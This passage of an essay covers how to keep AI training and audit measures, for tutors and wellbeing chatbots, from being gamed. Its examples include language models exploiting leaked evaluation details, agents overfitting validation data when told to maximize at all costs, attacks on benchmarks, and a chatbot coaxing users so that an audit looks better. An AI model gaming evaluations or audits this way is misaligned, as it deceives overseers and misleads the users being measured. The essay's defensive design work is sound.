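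E[w₁π₁ + w₂π₂] = E[w₁]π₁ + E[w₂]π₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the random weights and π₁ and π₂ are performance on the two tasks. If the weights don't depend on the performance, the algorithm ends up optimizing for their averages, as if nobody had randomized anything.

Scoring the tutor on the weaker of the two skills does change the incentive. Ten hours spent on equations then earn nothing, while an even split earns 10 points. But one badly measured skill can decide the whole score.

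Hiding fixed weights doesn't help much either, because a training algorithm needs only the rewards. Anyone could work out ten hidden weights from about ten exact scores for sufficiently different performances. Secrecy is more useful against human providers, who see their results once a year and have to guess the weights.

Keeping test content secret can also reduce learning. Edward Lazear argued in 2006 that when learning takes pupils a lot of effort, announcing what the test will cover works better. Pupils who can't learn the whole subject may otherwise give up, when they could have learned part of it.

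A payer can instead publish the weights and set them lower for whatever is easiest to fake. Daniel Björkegren and colleagues tried this in Kenya with a phone app that paid people according to their phone use. When people knew the rules, weights that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake worked better than ordinary ones. For a wellbeing score, this would mean giving less weight to answers that rise after a single pleasant conversation. Identifying those answers would take experiments, and the list would change as the optimizer improved.

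### Matching designs to exploits

Developers of AI tutors benefit most from fresh questions, and they can use audit items to check whether the questions are fresh enough. For wellbeing scores, changing when people answer will usually help more than changing the wording, since the main risk is a change in the person who answers.

| Design | Exploit it blocks | Exploit it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
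| New questions in a familiar style | Memorized answers | Coaching on recurring patterns | Writing and linking |
| Audit items | Undetected preparation for predictable content or style | Anything that raises routine and audit answers alike | Noisy results and longer tests |
| Exposure control | Sharing of the most popular questions | Leaks of the whole pool | A large calibrated pool |
| Matrix sampling | Drilling one short test | Influences on every answer, such as mood | No simple individual scores |
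| Wellbeing item bank | Rehearsal of particular statements | Changes in mood or standards | Calibration, and trends that are harder to read |
| Forced choice | Agreeing with everything | Picking whichever option looks better | Overall level of wellbeing largely lost |
| Anchoring vignettes | Easier standards for everyone | Easier standards for oneself | Longer surveys and doubtful assumptions |
| Experience sampling | Cheering people up just before a survey | Keeping people amused all day | Frequent interruptions and skipped prompts |
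| Delayed follow-up | Effects that soon wear off | Lasting false beliefs, and dropout | Slow feedback |
| Hidden or random weights | Human providers who concentrate on a few items | Training that maximizes the average reward | Less guidance for honest providers |

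## Keeping the checking measure apart from the optimized one

Every question format in the table above can be exploited in some way, so a developer also needs a separate way to check whether gains are real. A separate check costs more than using one measure both to reward improvement and to track it, but Neal argues that school tests can't serve both purposes well, and the reasons apply to AI systems too.

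### One test, two jobs

To compare scores across years, a test must reuse some questions, and teachers can use these to prepare the next class. New questions are also partly predictable, because agencies try them out and keep those that fit their statistical model, and question writers learn to produce more of the same kind. The features that make scores comparable therefore also make coaching easier, and coaching then makes the scores unreliable for tracking changes over time as well.

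Neal's most striking example is the exam for American accountants. The pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, which the accountants' institute attributed to better-prepared candidates. In 2011 the institute changed the question formats but left that section's content largely alone, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth in one year before partly recovering in 2012. Neal attributes the drop to preparation companies, which had learned to teach the old format and needed time to learn the new one. A rush of strong candidates trying to pass before the change might explain some of the drop, but probably not the five-year rise.

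### Pay for percentile

A test used only for rewards can change its format without warning, because it only has to rank pupils. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, describe how to pay teachers this way:

1. At the start of the year, compare each pupil with pupils elsewhere who have the same earlier achievement and are in similar classes.
2. At the end of the year, give everyone a completely new test and work out each pupil's percentile within the comparison group.
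3. Add up the percentiles of each teacher's pupils and pay a bonus in proportion to the total.

Suppose a teacher has three pupils, who do at least as well as 50%, 70% and 90% of their comparison groups. The total is 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.1, so at $1,000 a point the bonus is $2,100. A much harder test would have lowered everyone's scores but left the ranks and the bonus about the same. Because there is no pass mark, teachers have no reason to concentrate on pupils just below one. Barlevy and Neal prove that a suitable bonus can lead teachers to put the socially best amount of effort into every pupil, if the contests are fair and teachers have no private knowledge that they are better or worse than their competitors.

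Paying teachers by percentile has done fairly well in trials. Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016) tested three pay schemes with teachers in 216 schools in western China. Teachers paid by percentile outperformed those paid for class averages or average gains, and pupils throughout the class benefited. In rural Uganda, Gilligan et al. (2018) found that percentile bonuses for sixth-grade teachers raised attendance two school years later from 56% to 60%. Attendance is a useful outcome because teachers can't raise it by teaching test-taking tricks.

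Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that their scheme does nothing about cheating, or about qualities such as curiosity that a test may leave out. It also can't show whether pupils are learning more than they did five years ago. If every teacher coaches equally well, the ranks stay the same, so they want a separate test without stakes to track progress.

### Three measures for an AI system

Training an AI model takes far more scores than a careful test can supply, so a company could use one measure for training, another for deciding which version to release, and an audit measure that its developers don't see.

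The release measure resembles the test for teachers' bonuses. The company needs to know only which version did better, so it can ask new questions each time. For example, it could form 1,000 pairs of users with equal life satisfaction and randomly give one user in each pair the new version. If that user later scores higher in 560 pairs and lower in the rest, the new version did better in 56% of pairs, and this result doesn't depend on the size of the steps between answers. But the new version may have done better by flattering people more effectively. The audit measure has to detect this and show trends over years, so its questions must stay much the same. Developers could easily prepare for those questions if they saw them.

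For a wellbeing chatbot, the three measures might look like this:

| | Training | Release | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Short questions, changed often | New selection from a large bank each time | Same core questions every year |
| Method | Ratings and predicted ratings | Survey outside the app | Interviews and records, such as unpaid rent |
| Timing | Minutes to days | Several weeks | Six months or more |
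| Informant | User | User | Relative or friend, and official records |
| Administrator | Product team | Separate team in the company | Outside organization |
| What developers learn | Every score | Which version won | Whether they may continue |

The AI system shouldn't have access to the audit either. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that leading language models exploited leaked details of the evaluation while searching for better programs, even though nobody had framed the task as an attack.

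A second measure with different questions can still miss a false gain if it shares the first one's weakness. Suppose users' scores on the training scale rise by 0.36 standard deviations, of which 0.10 is real and 0.26 comes from users judging their lives by easier standards. A second questionnaire filled in by the same users might pick up nine tenths of the false gain. It would then rise by 0.33, and the gap of only 0.03 could reassure the company. Researchers normally want a new scale to correlate strongly with an established one, but for an audit measure, a very strong correlation can be a sign that the two share faults.

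Who administers the checking measure also matters. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. An AI company that hires its own wellbeing auditor gives that auditor the same incentive to report favorable results that Gujarat's auditors normally had.

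### How a held-out measure wears out

Even a well-chosen measure becomes less trustworthy if developers keep using it to choose between versions. A team might make hundreds of small changes to an AI system and keep each one that raises its score on the same hidden exam. Some of these changes happen to help only with that exam's questions. Each one inflates the score very little, but the effect accumulates because each new version builds on the last.

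Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, summarize how fast the error can grow. With n test cases and k looks at the score, the largest error grows roughly as

√(log k / n)

if the team chose all k versions in advance. If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the worst case is

√(k / n).

Adding random noise to the reported scores reduces this to about k^(1/4)/√n. The table applies these formulas to 10,000 test cases. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the growth down each column is more informative than the exact values.

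| Looks | Versions chosen in advance | Adaptive choices, worst case | Adaptive choices with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

A team going from 100 looks to 10,000 would need twice as many test cases to keep the error constant if it had chosen everything in advance. In the adaptive worst case, it would need 100 times as many, or 10 times as many with noise.

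Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem with data in which the variables had no relation to the label. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. An analyst picked 500 variables that seemed to be related to the label in both sets and combined them to predict it. The measured accuracy on the held-out cases was over 63%, but the true accuracy was 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

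Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can query the held-out data only through the algorithm.
2. For each query, the algorithm compares the result on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, with some noise added, it simply returns the training result.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out result with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
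4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and the budget is 20. A tutor's students get 68% of the training questions right and 66% of the held-out ones, so the algorithm returns 68% and the team learns only that the two results are close. With another version of the tutor, students get 75% and 64%. The algorithm adds a little noise to the held-out result and returns 65%, and the budget falls to 19. Because sound results hardly use up the budget, the held-out data can confirm a huge number of them. In the experiment with random labels, the method correctly showed that the analyst had found nothing.

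*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes a simpler precaution. It repeatedly splits the questions, using one part to help choose a system and the other to score it.

### How much wear to expect

Overfitting to a reused test set is worst under deliberate attack and has been much milder in ordinary development. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined over 100 machine-learning competitions, comparing reused test sets with ones used only once, and found little evidence of severe overfitting.

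AI research agents can also do well with very little feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told some agents only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. Such short answers also limit how much an agent can learn about the test. With 5,000 test cases, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the first recorded score is within 2.4 percentage points of the truth and the seventh within 4.7, with 95% confidence for the whole series. But when the agents had access to the validation data and instructions to maximize the score at all costs, the score was more than 10% too good at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

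Reporting several results at once weakens this protection, because a version can then be the best in many different ways. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes attacks on four language-model benchmarks. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, its system ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw task-by-task results for every system that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The paper leaves open how often this happens in ordinary development. Still, an auditor who measures sleep, friendships, mood and debt would do well to keep the separate results private and give developers a single yes or no.

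Like the retest of the best of 100 chatbot versions, the reusable holdout protects against lucky results but not against a faulty measure, which is a serious limitation when measuring wellbeing. If a chatbot's warm manner inflates scores equally in the training and held-out groups, the result will still pass the check.

### Monitoring the gap

To catch this, the company or its auditor can compare the gain on the optimized measure with the gain on the audit measure:

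1. Before optimization starts, find out how strongly the audit measure responds to real changes. For instance, if losing a job lowers users' own ratings by 0.4 standard deviations and their relatives' ratings by 0.2, the relatives' ratings respond half as much, so the auditor should double any gain in them.
2. Randomly assign some users to keep the unoptimized version.
3. After each major update, calculate how much higher the optimized group scores than the control group on each measure. Then

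   gap = gain on the optimized measure − adjusted gain on the audit measure.

4. Test measurement invariance between the two groups. This can detect changes that affect some items more than others, while the gap can detect an even rise across all items.
5. Decide before seeing any results how large the gap may become, and who has the authority to stop the optimization.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Each group has 2,000 users, and a relative rates each user's life satisfaction. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, and the auditor doubles the gain in the relatives' ratings. All gains are in standard deviations, relative to the control group.

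| Update | Gain in users' ratings | Adjusted gain in relatives' ratings | Gap (95% interval) | Invariance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) | Passed |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | Passed |
| Third | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.15 to 0.37) | Two intercepts higher |

Suppose the company decides to tolerate a gap of up to 0.15. It could stop only when the interval is entirely above zero, which would mean stopping after the third update. Or it could stop whenever the interval includes gaps above 0.15, which would mean stopping after the second. The first rule gives a company an incentive to run a small, noisy audit, because wide intervals rarely exclude zero.

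The second rule gives the company a reason to pay for a larger audit. With 2,000 users per group, the rule would stop about 22% of updates that caused no inflation. With 8,000 per group, it would stop almost none of them. At either size, an update with a true gap of 0.15 would have only a 2.5% chance of passing.

Stopping should lead to an investigation. A gap can arise because users feel calmer in ways their relatives haven't noticed. It can also stay small while scores are inflated, if users have told their relatives the same rosy story they tell themselves.

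### Objections to separate measures

People may not try hard on a measure that has no consequences for them. In a 2005 review, Steven Wise and Christine DeMars found that motivated students scored on average over half a standard deviation higher than unmotivated ones. Random assignment helps because low effort should affect both groups about equally, but careless answers still make real gains look smaller. If a fifth of the relatives tick boxes at random, a real gain of 0.30 shows up as 0.24, which creates a false gap of 0.06. A flat payment for completing the survey, whatever the answers, should help.

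Some users also have no close relative or friend to ask. They may be the people most affected by a companion chatbot, so an audit that leaves them out could miss the worst harm. Interviews by an outside organization would reach more of them but cost more. The survey of relatives would already cost $320,000 per check, assuming 8,000 users in each of two groups and $20 for each pair of user and relative. That is too much to spend on every small change but seems reasonable before a major release.

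Privacy is a more serious objection, because the audit asks one person about another's life and may use official records. Anderson and colleagues want wellbeing surveys to collect little data, and only with consent. The same limits should apply here. The outside organization could keep the individual answers to itself and tell the company only whether the gap is acceptable.

The reusable holdout adds noise to provide *differential privacy*. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains this as a guarantee that changing one person's data hardly affects the probability of any result. The same noise can therefore protect respondents and keep the measure reliable for longer. But it limits only what the organization's published results reveal about people, and someone still has to collect their answers.

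The hardest objection is that an audit measure becomes a target once it can stop a release. A team judged by the gap between the two measures could reduce it by inflating the audit measure, for example by having the chatbot encourage users to tell their families how well they are doing. Keeping the measure secret delays this, but staff will eventually learn which versions fail and guess why. The auditor can limit the number of checks, give only yes-or-no answers and keep a further measure in reserve. No audit measure will stay reliable forever even with these precautions, so someone also has to check whether it still works.

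### Oversight that checks its own instruments

The essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposes a permanent monitoring function to look for signs that an AI evaluation is losing its meaning. These signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, evidence that test material has leaked into training, and gains that don't appear in real-world outcomes. The essay also recommends using several evaluators with different incentives and adding a sunset clause, so that every major evaluation expires unless someone validates it again.

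For a wellbeing scale, the equivalent signs would include scores crowding near the maximum and no longer responding to events such as losing a job. Neither would prove that the scores are inflated, because people may really be more satisfied or better able to cope, but either would be a reason to collect outside evidence.

The essay borrows a distinction from the management theorist Chris Argyris. In *single-loop learning*, people replace a test that no longer works with a better one, while in *double-loop learning* they also ask why they trusted the old one. If relatives' ratings stop rising while users' ratings keep climbing, a single-loop response might be to write a new life-satisfaction questionnaire. A double-loop response might be to ask whether the company should be optimizing what users say about their lives at all.

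Existing regulation offers partial precedents. The US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of AI-enabled medical devices for a plan describing how the device may change and how they will validate the changes. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. But a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited in the essay, found that such monitoring was still underdeveloped compared with testing before release. According to the essay, the monitoring itself also risks becoming predictable.

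Many machine-learning benchmarks have been reused for years with little damage, so treating the decay of every measure as inevitable goes too far. Retiring a measure on a fixed date could discard a sound one and interrupt a useful trend. Requiring new validation by that date avoids this, and the date could be moved earlier if there is an unexplained gap.

When an auditor has to replace a scale, they can give the old and new scales together to the control group for a year. The link between the two scales would then be based on people whose answers the optimized system hasn't influenced.
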